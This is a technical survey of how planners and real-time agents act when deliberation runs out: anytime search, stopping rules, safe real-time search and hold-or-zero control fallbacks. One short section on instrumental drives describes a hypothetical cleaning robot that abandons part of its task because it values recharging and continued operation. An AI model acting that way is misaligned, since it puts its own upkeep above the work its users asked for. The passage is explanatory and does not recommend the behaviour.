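# What planners and real-time agents do when their thinking time runs out

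## Why agents run out of thinking time, and what can take over

A real-time agent is a program or machine that has to choose its actions while its surroundings keep changing. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots, drones and many game-playing programs are examples. The agent selects an action through *deliberation*, a computation which may be a search through possible plans, a numerical optimisation, or a pass through a neural network. Sometimes the agent has to act before deliberation has produced anything usable. It still does something, even if its motors only keep turning as they were, and whatever determines that behaviour is its *fallback*.

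Researchers in planning and robotics have worked on the problem since the 1980s. It has returned with language models that reason at length before they act.

### What a moving world charges for deliberation

In a game of chess without a clock, a player can think for an hour and the position will stay the same. In most situations outside such games, things change while the agent thinks. The section *Computational Limits* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that it may be little use to take 10 minutes to work out what was the best thing to do 10 minutes ago. In its worked example, the agent finds better actions as it computes, but the penalty for waiting grows at a constant rate. The value of the best action found so far, minus the penalty, is highest at about 2.5 time units, so the agent should act then. If it waits longer than 4.3 units, it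 would have done better to act on its first guess. The constant rate is a simplification, since real penalties usually depend on deadlines that the agent may not know.

Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, separates two effects of deliberation that this penalty combines. Deliberation uses up resources, mainly computing time, and its answer loses relevance if the environment changes in the meantime. A faster processor reduces this loss of relevance but cannot eliminate it.

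*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) gives the classic example of a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects on at irregular intervals. The robot must classify each object after it clears the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but a correct answer that comes too late is worth no more than no answer. If the robot only has to press a button, it can deliberate almost until the deadline. If it has to grasp the object, it must stop deliberating early enough to reach for it. Dean and Boddy also analyse a case with no fixed deadline, where the goal is just to finish soon. The robot should then stop deliberating once another second of thought would save less than a second of movement.

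Current language models can do much worse when the environment keeps running while they think. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 50 web and game tasks, such as winning a live auction or steering a snake to five apples. Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort completed 70% of the tasks when the environment paused during computation, but 14% when it kept running. Slow servers could explain part of that drop, so Tang and colleagues added a simulated clock that advances one second for every 64 tokens (word fragments) the model generates. Under this clock, longer reasoning made Claude worse, lowering its completion rate from 44% at low effort to 30% at high effort, while Kimi-K3 improved from 24% to 36%. The best amount of reasoning evidently differs between models, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same across tasks either.

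### The loop and its deadline

A real-time agent has to observe, deliberate and act before the world has changed too much, then repeat. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares this cycle with the synchronous one in which most language-model agents learn. In the synchronous cycle, the agent observes the state and deliberates until it has finished, and the environment takes its next step only after the agent acts. In the real-time cycle, the environment has an update interval. When the interval ends, the software checks whether the agent has an action ready. The environment applies that action, or a null action if there isn't one, and moves on. If the interval is long enough, the real-time cycle becomes the synchronous one, which is why the problem of running out of thinking time doesn't show up in slow tasks.

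Schneider and colleagues trained a small language model in synchronous versions of the arcade games Frogger and Snake, then shortened the interval from 400 generated tokens to 50. The model lost at least 97% of its reward.

Missing the deadline also does damage because the late answer is for a state that no longer exists. Schneider and colleagues call this the stale-state problem. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, saw it in an agent that reasoned across several game steps and then carried out its plan. The agent's average score over three games fell from 0.92 to 0.05 (out of 1) as its allowance per step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. In one game of Snake, the snake moved forward while the agent was reasoning, and the finished plan, made for the old position, steered it into a wall.

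### How far ahead, and what lies beyond

Few agents can follow the consequences of an action to the end, so time pressure usually first reduces how far ahead they look. *Planning depth* is the number of steps a planner looks ahead before estimating the rest. A chess player who thinks three moves ahead has a planning depth of three. The *leaf value* is the planner's estimate of the future worth of the state where its lookahead stops. The chess player gets this estimate by judging the position after those three moves, perhaps by adding up the pieces. A *cached value* is a stored estimate of how good a state or action is, which the agent uses without working out why it is good. A commuter relies on one when taking the usual street because it has generally been quick, without checking for today's roadworks.

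A planner can compute its leaf values afresh or read them from the cache. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, describe the combination of planning and cache as "plan-until-habit". For planning depth k, the value of a choice is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV

where each r is a reward that the planner foresees at one step, V is the cached value of what comes afterwards, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At depth zero only V remains, and behaviour is pure habit. The factor in front of V shows how the balance shifts in between. With γ at 0.9, the planner multiplies V by about 0.35 when it looks ten steps ahead and by 0.81 when it looks two. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of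 prospective planning using information values*, use the same arithmetic to explain why a deeper search gives a more certain answer: cached values are unreliable in a changing environment, and each further step of lookahead discounts their error once more.

People seem to make this trade too. Keramati and colleagues gave two groups of 15 people about 400 rounds of a three-stage choice task with a moving reward. One group had 2 seconds for each response and the other had 700 milliseconds. The pattern of repeated and changed first choices indicated how far ahead people had planned. Both groups mixed full planning with a shallower strategy that looked one step ahead and used a cached value for what came after, and the hurried group relied more on the shallower strategy. The groups were small, and no one's first-stage behaviour required a purely habitual explanation, so the finding is that people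 planned less deeply under time pressure, not that they stopped planning.

### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

Whether an interrupted computation produces an answer depends on its design. Dean and Boddy coined the term *anytime algorithm* for a procedure that the agent can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that returns some answer whenever it stops, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way with time. Procedures of fixed length, by contrast, yield nothing until they finish. A robot that has too little time to finish one must carry out what Dean and Boddy call a default reaction. They thought this was tolerable where the available time hardly varies, but a poor approach elsewhere.

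Zilberstein, who had worked on the question with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, drew a further line. A *contract algorithm* also gives better answers for more time, but it needs its time limit in advance and may have nothing to return before then. A baker with an hour to spare picks a recipe that takes an hour, and after thirty minutes has only batter. (Zilberstein counts contract algorithms as anytime algorithms too, and uses "interruptible" for those that can stop without notice. The narrower use of "anytime", for the interruptible sort alone, is the convenient one when the subject is interruption.)

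Contract algorithms are easier to build, and Zilberstein reports a general construction that makes any of them interruptible for a small, constant penalty in time. It runs the algorithm repeatedly with increasing time limits and keeps the latest finished answer. However, an anytime algorithm has no answer to return until it produces its first one, so an agent whose deadline might come sooner also needs another fallback.

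### What can determine behaviour at a timeout

The candidates differ mainly in what somebody, or some earlier computation, had to prepare.

| Fallback | What happens at the timeout | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | The agent carries out the best complete plan that the interrupted search has found so far | At least one complete plan from the current search |
| Last command | The previous command stays in force | Only the output of the previous step |
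| Fixed default action | The agent does one set thing, such as stopping or waiting | A designer's choice, made once for every situation |
| Stored tail of an old plan | The agent continues with the unused steps of its last finished plan | A plan of several steps, computed from an older observation |
| Backup policy | A simpler controller brings the system into a safe set and keeps it there | The controller, and an analysis of the states from which it succeeds |
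| Learned policy or cached value | The agent takes the action that training or experience favours | The training or experience itself |

Many search algorithms produce an incumbent as a by-product, because they find a passable plan early and then look for better ones. Some robot policies output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future commands from one computation, so they have a stored tail without extra work. A *safe set* consists of states that violate no safety limit and from which the system can continue without violating one. A car stopped on the hard shoulder would usually be in the safe set, but one stopped in the fast lane would not.

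The fallbacks also differ in how much they reflect the current situation. An incumbent comes from a search that started with a recent observation. The stored tail of an old plan is based on an older observation, and a held command may be based on an even older one if several deadlines have passed. A fixed default action ignores the situation. Backup policies and learned policies use the current state, but their response to it was determined in advance, and a backup policy is designed to keep the system safe whatever the task. Engineers can use several fallbacks in sequence, for instance the incumbent if there is one, then the old plan until it runs out, then a full stop.

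A fixed default action is not always neutral. Dean and Boddy's formal model treats it as neutral by including a null reaction that takes no time and has a utility of zero. That is reasonable for their conveyor belt, where an object simply goes by unsorted. On a road full of cars, doing nothing is also an action, and often a bad one. Wen and colleagues had to choose a default action for each of their games. In Snake and in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the agent keeps moving in the same direction, which amounts to holding the last command. In the cooking game Overcooked, it stands idle.

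### Late, empty or rejected

An agent can need its fallback for quite different reasons, and discussions of "timeouts" often run them together.

The simplest case is a late decision. In Tang and colleagues' version of Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, each move had a limit of 10 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the limit in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates, and its first decision took 12.52 seconds. More time would have helped, and an anytime algorithm would probably have been able to play its best move so far.

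A computation can also end on time with no acceptable answer. A route planner may establish that no path satisfies all its constraints, or a language model may stop generating without having named a legal action, in which case Tang and colleagues' software inserts "wait". More time may not help. The agent also has no earlier acceptable answer to fall back on, unless it relaxes a constraint.

A monitor can also reject the agent's answer. A *safety filter* is a component that checks each proposed command and changes or replaces it when safety could no longer be assured. Suppose a delivery robot's planner proposes a turn well within its time limit, but the filter calculates that the robot could not then brake for a pedestrian. The planner finished on time, but the robot may not use its answer. It can't fall back on the incumbent either, because that is the plan the filter rejected. The replacement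 has to come from a source the filter already accepts as safe, typically a backup policy.

Software can hide these differences. The agent loop that Wen and colleagues publish has a single line that substitutes the default action whenever the agent returns no valid one, whether the model was still reasoning or had produced something unusable. That is reasonable for a game. But if a log records only "default action", someone investigating why a machine stood still cannot tell whether the planner was late or the problem had no solution, and a faster planner would help only with lateness.

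### Fallbacks and instrumental drives

Designers and training processes set most fallbacks before anyone knows what situation the agent will need them in. These fallbacks therefore tend to favour things that help with nearly every task, such as a charged battery, a few more seconds, or staying in operation.

An *instrumental drive* is a tendency to seek something useful for many goals, such as energy, time or continued operation, even where it no longer serves the task. A cleaning robot shows such a drive if it has ample charge to finish the floor but leaves the last square metre dirty because its stored value for returning to the charger is high. It does not if it returns because it could not otherwise finish. Whether running out of thinking time makes an instrumental drive more likely depends on how the agent's fallback works, and the answer may differ between a held command and a cached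 value.

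## What an interrupted search hands back

If an agent falls back on the incumbent, it matters how soon the search produces its first complete plan and how bad that plan can be.

### Weighted A* and Anytime Repairing A*

Most anytime path planners build on A*, the standard algorithm for finding a cheapest path through a graph of states. A* keeps an open list of states that it has reached but not yet looked beyond. For a state n on this list, g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and the heuristic h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. At each step A* takes the state with the lowest value of

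f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

and expands it, which means adding its neighbours to the list. The search ends when the goal itself has the lowest value. If h never overestimates, the path found is then a cheapest one. The trouble is that A* must first expand every state that might lie on a cheaper path, and on a large map this can take far longer than the agent has.

Weighted A* multiplies the heuristic by a factor ε greater than 1:

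f(n) = g(n) + εh(n)

States that seem close to the goal now come up sooner, so the search usually reaches it after many fewer expansions. The path may cost more than necessary, but never more than ε times the lowest possible cost, C. When the search takes the goal from the list, either the path it found is optimal or some state n on an optimal path is still on the list, with g(n) equal to the cost of reaching n along that path. Because h does not overestimate, g(n) + h(n) is at most C, so g(n) + εh(n) is at most εC. The search took the goal before n, so the goal's value is also at most εC. That value is the cost of the path found, since h is zero at the goal.

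Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun (2003) turned weighted A* into an anytime algorithm, Anytime Repairing A* (ARA*). It runs weighted A* with a large ε and keeps the path it finds as its best so far. It then repeatedly lowers ε, re-sorts the open list and continues searching until ε reaches 1 or time runs out. It keeps the costs computed in earlier passes, so a new pass has to expand a state again only if an earlier pass found a cheaper way to reach it. Likhachev and colleagues tested ARA* on a simulated robot arm and on path planning for an outdoor rover.

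For example, a warehouse robot at its dock has to reach a shelf through junction A, B or C. The heuristic underestimates the distance from A to the shelf, because A is close in a straight line but opens onto a winding aisle.

| Junction | Minutes from dock | Minutes on to shelf | Whole route | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

With ε at 3, the search expands the dock and gives A the value 5 + 3 × 1 = 8. B gets 12 and C gets 17. The search then expands A, which adds the shelf to the list with a value of 11. That is now the lowest value on the list, so the pass ends.

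| Pass | Values on the open list | Junction expanded | Incumbent afterwards | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 3 | A 8, B 12, C 17 | A | Through A, 11 minutes | At most 3 times the best |
| ε = 1.5 | B 7.5, C 9.5, shelf 11 | B | Through B, 9 minutes | At most 1.5 times the best |
| ε = 1 | C 7, shelf 9 | C | Through C, 7 minutes | Best possible |

If the deadline falls after the first pass, the robot takes the 11-minute route. If it falls before the search has expanded A, the robot has no route, only a list of junctions with estimates. The three passes together expand four states, counting the dock, while three separate runs of weighted A* would have expanded nine.

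The guarantee in the last column is often looser than necessary. No route can take less time than the lowest unweighted g + h still on the open list. After the first pass, that lowest value is 6 minutes, at B, so the 11-minute route takes at most 11/6, or about 1.8, times as long as the best route.

How long an agent must wait for its first solution depends heavily on the problem. In *Triangle Search*, Lemons, Ruml and colleagues (2023) compared ARA* with several other anytime searches, including their own, which widens and deepens its search by one step in each round. On the 15-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, their algorithm gave the best solutions from a tenth of a second onward. But when the task was to sort a stack of 50 pancakes by flipping, at least one version of ARA* had solved every instance before their algorithm had solved any. A designer who needs an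 answer by a certain time would have to measure the wait on the actual task.

The best solution found so far can also become unusable while the search is improving it, for example if someone leaves a pallet in the aisle. Likhachev, Ferguson and colleagues extended the method in *Anytime Search in Dynamic Graphs* (2008) so that it repairs its current solution when the map changes instead of starting again. They demonstrated it on two physical robots.

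### Making a contract algorithm interruptible

Making a contract algorithm interruptible through repeated runs multiplies the time it needs by a constant factor. In the version Russell and Zilberstein published in 1991, each run has twice the time limit of the one before, and the factor is four.

Suppose the runs last 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. They finish at 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. At 14.9 seconds, the 8-second run is lost and the agent has to use the answer from the 4-second run. If the deadline had been known in advance, a single run could have used all 14.9 seconds, about 3.7 times as long.

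In general, the run of length 2ᵏ finishes at time 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 and the next one at 2ᵏ⁺² − 1. An interruption at time T between the two returns the answer from the run of length 2ᵏ, and T is less than four times 2ᵏ. The interruptible version is therefore always at least as good as the contract algorithm would have been with a quarter of the time, so a processor four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline. Doubling is also the best constant multiplier. If each run is r times as long as the one before, the worst-case ratio of T to the length of the last completed run is r²/(r − 1), which is 4 when r is 2 and 4.5 when r is 1.5 or 3.

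The argument assumes that a longer run never gives a worse answer and that the first run has finished. It also does not account for changes in the world during the search. In the example, the 4-second run began 3 seconds after the start, so by 14.9 seconds its answer is based on an observation almost 12 seconds old.

### When to stop thinking

If nothing interrupts the agent, it has to decide when to act. For this it needs a *performance profile*, a record of how the quality of an algorithm's answers depends on computing time. Designers usually obtain one by running the algorithm on many sample problems. If Q(t) is the expected quality after time t and K(t) is the loss from waiting that long, in the same units, then the more general form of Dean and Boddy's stopping rule is to continue as long as Q is rising faster than K. With steadily diminishing returns, the best time to stop is when the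 two rates are equal.

For the warehouse robot, computing time and travel time are both measured in minutes. The second pass shortens the route by 2 minutes. If the robot stands still while computing, the pass is worth running if it takes 1 minute but not if it takes 3. The robot cannot calculate the exact saving beforehand, but it can get an upper limit from the open list. After the second pass, the incumbent takes 9 minutes and no route can take less than 7, so further search can save at most 2 minutes and will lose time overall if it lasts longer than that.

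The rule can go badly wrong when returns do not diminish. *Metareasoning for Interleaved Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Shperberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner with two partial plans, each of which needs about five more minutes of computation, and six minutes left before both expire. One more minute on either plan gains nothing, so a rule based only on the next minute would give no reason to continue. Sharing the time equally would complete neither plan. Elboher and colleagues use a performance profile, which gives the probability of finishing within a given time, and judge each plan by the block of time with the highest average return. This favours spending nearly all six minutes on one plan.

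### Tree search with few simulations

In some searches, a neural network supplies a kind of answer from the start. The best-known example is Monte Carlo tree search in game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017. The search runs many simulations, each of which starts from the current position and follows moves down a tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The neural network estimates the value of that position, and the search adds the estimate to the running average of every move along the way. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most simulations.

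At each position in the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that went through move a, and n(a) is the number of those simulations. N is the number of simulations through all moves at that position, and c is a constant. P(a) is the probability that the policy, a second output of the same network, assigns to a before any search. The second term steers the search toward moves with a high P(a), and it shrinks as n(a) grows.

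Suppose there are three moves with P at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and c is 1. Simulations of the first move return 0, those of the second return 0.3, and an untried move counts as 0. The second move is better, but if the search breaks the initial tie in favour of the highest P, the first three simulations all go to the first move. The second move then scores higher, at 0.2 × √3, or about 0.35, against 0.7 × √3 / 4, or about 0.30. It takes nine simulations in total for the second move to have had more than the first. If the program has to move after three, it plays the move with the policy's highest P without having tried another.

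The delay can be much longer. As long as the favourite's average is no better than the value assumed for an untried move a, the search first tries a once the favourite has had more than P(favourite)/P(a) − 1 simulations. If the network gives the favourite 90% and a good move 1%, that is about 90 simulations. A tree search interrupted early therefore returns something close to the network's learned habit. Its few leaf values come from the same network, so what the network has learned to value affects the rest of the result.

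This is only as good as the network. Elboher and colleagues also tried scheduling a planner's computing time with a plain Monte Carlo tree search, which used random simulations and no network. With 100 simulations before each decision, it did poorly in both success rate and running time. They attribute this to the extremely large search space, which more specialised methods handled better.

### Searching with a fixed limit for every action

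An anytime search takes longer to find its first complete plan on a larger map, and some agents cannot wait that long. In *On Backtracking in Real-time Heuristic Search*, Bulitko and Bulitko (2018) give the example of the game company BioWare, which allowed 1 to 3 milliseconds of planning for all the characters finding paths at the same time. *Real-time heuristic search* fits within such limits because the agent looks a short distance ahead, moves, and looks again, without first finding a complete plan.

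The original algorithm of this family, Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), dates from 1990. In its simplest form, it looks one step ahead and adds the cost of reaching each neighbouring state to that state's heuristic value. The agent moves to the neighbour with the lowest sum. If that sum is higher than the stored heuristic value of the state the agent is leaving, the algorithm raises the stored value to match, so the agent corrects its heuristic as it travels.

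The correction gets the agent out of blind alleys. Suppose the agent is at Y, the closed end of an alley, and the goal is two steps away on the other side of the wall, so h(Y) is 2. The only way out leads through X, where h is 3, and then W, where h is 4. Moving to X gives a sum of 1 + 3 = 4, so the algorithm raises h(Y) to 4 and the agent moves to X. There both Y and W give a sum of 5, so h(X) rises to 5. If the agent goes back to Y, h(Y) rises to 6 and the agent returns to X, from where W is now clearly better. Without the corrections, the agent would go back and forth between X and Y forever.

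Later algorithms look further ahead. One is LSS-LRTA*, which *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Gall and Ruml, 2019) uses as its starting point. The planner expands a fixed number of states in the order A* would, starting from the agent's position. It then updates the heuristic values of all those states, working back from the edge of the searched area. The agent heads for the state on that edge with the lowest f, and the cycle repeats.

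The method relies on the agent being able to turn back. Cserna and colleagues point out that it does not check whether a path leads to a *dead end*, a state from which the agent cannot reach any goal. If a dead end lies just beyond the searched area, the agent may commit to the state right before it.

Momentum makes this worse. A car on a narrow track that covers 10 cells per step and can slow down by 1 cell per step needs another 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 cells to stop. If there is a wall 40 cells ahead, the car is already in a dead end, but a search three steps deep reaches at most 36 cells, even if the car accelerates. Every state the search examines is free of obstacles, and the heuristic ranks the fastest of them highest.

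### Splitting the time between the goal and safety

Cserna, Doyle and colleagues responded with SafeRTS in *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (2018). This algorithm spends part of each cycle looking for a way to safety. In this line of work, a state is safe if the agent can still reach a goal from it. This differs slightly from membership in a safe set. For example, a robot locked in an empty room is in no danger, but it isn't safe in this sense if its goal is outside. The designer supplies a test that recognises some states as probably safe, such as a car standing still, and an estimate of how far any state is from a safe one.

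Each planning cycle then works as follows.

1. The planner expands 10 states in the usual way, looking for the goal.
2. It takes the most promising state at the edge of the search and spends up to 10 expansions on finding a path from there to a safe state.
3. If it finds one, it records the states along the path as safe. If it fails, it doubles the allowance for both kinds of search. It repeats these steps until the cycle's time is up.
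4. It marks every state that leads to a safe state as safe too.
5. It picks the best state at the edge that has a safe state on the way to it, and the agent moves to the last safe state on that path.

If no path contains a safe state, the agent stays where it is. If the problem doesn't allow standing still, the algorithm gives up. The agent thus always tries to have a route to safety before it moves, though the route is only as reliable as the designer's test for safe states.

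SafeRTS can spend half of its expansions on safety, so it does not look as far ahead as LSS-LRTA*, but in the 2018 experiments it avoided dead ends at far higher rates. The 2019 paper improves how SafeRTS divides its time. SafeRTS often tries to prove the safety of a state that is at the edge of the search at that moment but well inside it by the end of the cycle. Cserna and colleagues prove that finishing the search for the goal before starting the safety proofs never takes more expansions and may take fewer. A route to safety from a state at the edge also shows that every state leading to it is safe, and is shorter than a route from further back. Their new framework, the Real-time Framework for Safety (RTFS), therefore reserves a fixed share of each cycle, at the end, for safety. If it finds that a state is a dead end, it discards that state and tries the next best.

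To compare the two, Cserna and colleagues built a simulated problem called Airspace. An aircraft has to cover a set distance, and each step moves it forward by as many cells as its altitude. Altitudes 0 and 1 are free of obstacles and count as safe. Higher up, each cell has a 5% chance of containing an obstacle, so flying higher is faster but more dangerous. At altitude 3, 95% of states are safe and a proof takes 4 steps on average. At altitude 19, only 6% are safe, and a successful proof is 32 steps long and takes 68 expansions to find.

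On random courses 100,000 cells long, RTFS flew faster than SafeRTS and came closer to the speed of a planner that knew every dead end in advance. In a simulation of moving traffic, neither algorithm was consistently better. On a racetrack, SafeRTS reached the goal sooner when lookahead time was short or moderate, although RTFS drove faster and could always head for its first choice. Cserna and colleagues conclude that the racetrack is unsuitable for evaluating such methods. That may be so, but the conclusion is convenient, and for a designer the better algorithm depends on the terrain. All the planners in these experiments avoided every dead end, so the 2019 results concern speed and provide no evidence that RTFS is safer.

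Cserna and colleagues also tested different ways for RTFS to divide its time. In Airspace with fewer obstacles, the aircraft flew faster when RTFS spent 10% of each cycle on the goal and 90% on securing a safe fallback than when it divided the time equally, because longer proofs of safety let the aircraft use the higher altitudes. Combining the 10/90 split with weighted A* at a weight of 1.1 doubled the performance, although they do not recommend these settings in general.

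SafeRTS and RTFS search for safety again in every cycle. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework for Efficient and Safe Indoor Planar Robot Navigation* (2026) takes safety values from reachability analysis, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can avoid collisions. The search uses these values to choose which states to expand and which to discard as dangerous.

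### Acting before the search has finished

Real-time search commits to an action in every cycle, whether or not it is a good time to act. A more flexible planner can choose when to act and can keep planning while an action is being carried out.

Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to be at an airport terminal in 30 minutes. It can take a lift down and catch a train that leaves in 6 minutes, or phone for a taxi. Neither plan is complete. The train takes 22 minutes and has an 80% chance of stopping at the right terminal; otherwise the agent will be late. The taxi plan takes 24 minutes plus the time to pay, which is equally likely to be 1 minute or 10. Finishing the train plan takes 7 minutes of computation, and finishing the taxi plan is equally likely to take 1 minute or 8.

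If the agent had to finish planning before doing anything, it would miss the train. It could then succeed only by taxi, and only if the computation took 1 minute and payment turned out to be quick, which has a probability of 0.25. The best strategy is to work on the taxi plan for 1 minute and phone for the taxi if both conditions hold. Otherwise, the agent takes the lift and boards the train, working out the rest of the plan on the way. This strategy succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

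Tests of the idea used simulated planning problems based on the 15-puzzle, with up to 50 partial plans competing for computing time. One scheduling rule succeeded with a probability of 0.18 when the agent had to complete a plan before acting, and 0.78 when the agent carried out an action whenever the plan it was working on would otherwise have expired.

Acting early is risky because it can rule out the plan that would have worked. An agent that takes the lift on its way to the train, for example, can no longer phone for the taxi, because the lift has no mobile reception. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023), which develops the approach further, identifies this risk as greatest when actions are irreversible.

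Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024), in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, implemented the approach in a working planner and found that the earlier model overestimated unfinished plans' chances of success. A wrong estimate wastes only a few expansions in an ordinary search, but it can be fatal when the planner acts on it. Their planner therefore acts early only if the estimated chance of success after acting exceeds the chance after waiting by a set margin, for which they tried 0.025, 0.1 and 0.25. The search must also have expanded at least 10 states beyond the action, so that the estimate is based on some exploration of what follows.

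Coles and colleagues compared their planner with a version that could not act early, on logistics tasks for one to three robots from a robotics competition. The advantage of acting early shrank as the simulated processor became faster. They think waiting could be better when the processor is fast enough to finish planning before the deadline, because acting early may commit the robots to a worse plan. When they reduced the minimum in the second condition from 10 expansions to 1, the planner that always waited did better on the faster processors. In all these tests, actions took exactly as long as expected and never failed, which is not guaranteed with real robots.

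### A plan for every starting time

An agent can also deal with the passing of time by preparing plans for every moment at which it might begin. Thomas, Shimony and colleagues call this any-start-time planning in *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (October 2026). Their example is a delivery robot waiting for a cook to finish a meal. The fast road takes 10 minutes and the slow road takes 20, but a freight train blocks the fast road from 3:20 to 3:40. If the robot leaves before 3:20, it should take the fast road. Between 3:20 and 3:30 the slow road is better, and from 3:30 it is best to wait for the train to pass. After 3:40 the fast road is open again. The robot can compute these plans while the meal is cooking, then look up the right one when it sets off.

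Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, RePEAT, finds the best plan for the earliest starting time and calculates how long it remains the best. It then plans again from the time when that plan stops being the best, and repeats this until it has covered all starting times. They prove that the space needed to store these plans grows only linearly with the size of the problem, if the passage of time only makes places and actions available or unavailable. Preparing for all eventualities is often considered impractical in planning because the number of plans generally grows exponentially.

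The alternative is to plan for the present moment and plan again if the result comes too late. Thomas and colleagues tested this on three grid maps with obstacles that appear and disappear. In 0.6%, 10.8% and 11.1% of cases, depending on the map, the plan was no longer valid by the time it was finished, even though planning took only milliseconds. The agent would then have to start planning again immediately, with no guarantee of ever being fast enough, and could remain at its starting point forever.

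Looking up a prepared plan took around a microsecond, but preparing the plans took much longer. RePEAT took under 100 seconds to prepare plans for the next 100 seconds of starting times in 34.5%, 36.1% and 80.5% of cases on the three maps, and some cases were still unfinished after half an hour. The agent therefore needs idle time beforehand on many of these problems. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could keep a set of evasive manoeuvres ready in case the car in front brakes hard. They did not test this, and their planner assumes complete knowledge of how every obstacle will move, so the car would have to rely on predictions of what other drivers will do.

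## Holding or zeroing the command at a missed deadline

Motor controllers work on a shorter time scale than path planners. Many must send the motor a new command about every 10 milliseconds. If the computation is late, there may be no solution found so far and no time to look for another plan. The simplest fallback is then a default action, either to *hold* the last command or to send *zero*.

A control loop can miss its deadline even when its optimiser is fast. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026) describes tests of a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps an instrument pointed at a target. The control period was 10 milliseconds, and the optimiser never took more than 2.8 milliseconds. But the loop also had to read sensors and send messages, and it overran in 100 of 12,588 cycles. The longest cycle took 44 milliseconds, more than four periods.

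In industry, misses often come in bursts. Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* that many manufacturers load their processors to over 80% to save money, and plan for the average computing time plus a margin. A temporary rush of other work can then make a controller miss several deadlines in a row. Lipari and Palopoli (2015) note in *Real-Time scheduling* that the longest computing time can be orders of magnitude above the average, so planning for the worst case would be expensive. A controller that never missed a deadline might also have to run so rarely that it controlled the machine less well.

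### The late computation and the command

When a computation misses its deadline, the system must either hold the motor's last command or set it to zero in the meantime. What to do with the late computation is a separate decision.

Under *Kill*, the operating system stops the late computation, discards its partial results and starts a new one from a fresh measurement. Under *Skip-Next*, the late computation continues into the next period, and no new one starts until it has finished. Either rule can be paired with hold or zero, so there are four combinations. Maggio and colleagues also describe a queue, in which the next computation starts while the late one is still running. The two compete for time and can make each other late.

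Skip-Next produces commands from old measurements. Kill avoids this, but if every computation takes one and a half periods, Kill never produces a command. Skip-Next would still produce one every two periods. Kill is also harder to implement. Lipari and Palopoli warn that a program must release any shared resources and leave its data in a consistent state before it aborts.

Hold can happen without anyone choosing it. In a common arrangement that Lipari and Palopoli describe, the controller writes each command into a buffer and the motor reads the buffer at fixed times. If the controller is late, the motor reads the old command again.

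### An unstable system and a hovering drone

Suppose that the error x of some system, its distance from where it should be, changes from one period to the next according to

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)

where u is the command. Without a command, the error grows by 20% per period, much as a pole balanced on its end falls faster the further it leans. The controller computes u = −0.9x, so an on-time command reduces the error to 0.3 times its previous size. The starting error is 1, the first command is on time and the next two are late.

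| Period | Command under hold | Error afterwards | Command under zero | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on time | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2, late | −0.9 | −0.54 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3, late | −0.9 | −1.548 | 0 | 0.432 |

The command of −0.9 suited an error of 1, but for an error of 0.3 the controller would have sent −0.27. The held command pushes the system past its target, and from then on the command and the system's own instability push in the same direction. After two misses, the error is larger than the original error of 1. If the command is set to zero instead, the error also grows, but only by 20% per period, starting from 0.3.

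The harm done by holding the last command depends on how forceful the controller is. In *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, Schenato (2009) studied commands that a wireless network loses at random, so that the motor gets no new command, just as when a computation is late. If the network loses half of the commands and only the size of the error matters, the best controller to combine with hold in this system is u = −0.375x. Over the same three periods, it leaves an error of 0.363, compared with 0.432 in the table. However, with this controller an on-time command leaves 0.825 of the error instead of 0.3, so the machine corrects itself more slowly when commands arrive on time.

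A hovering drone needs a constant push. If v is its upward speed, then

v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k) − g

where u is the speed that the rotors add in one period and g is the speed that gravity takes away. In a steady hover, v is zero and u equals g. If the controller misses its deadlines, hold keeps the drone where it is. Under zero, the drone loses g in every period. With a period of 20 milliseconds, ten misses in a row leave it falling at about 2 metres per second, 20 centimetres below where it was.

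The meaning of zero depends on how the designer defined the command. If the software measures thrust relative to the amount needed to hover, zero means hovering thrust and the drone stays up. That works only while the designer's figure for hovering thrust is right, and a gust or a heavier load will change the thrust needed. Maggio and colleagues give the example of a helicopter that has to keep its altitude in wind. Its command reflects the effort needed against the wind, so holding the command amounts to assuming that the wind stays the same.

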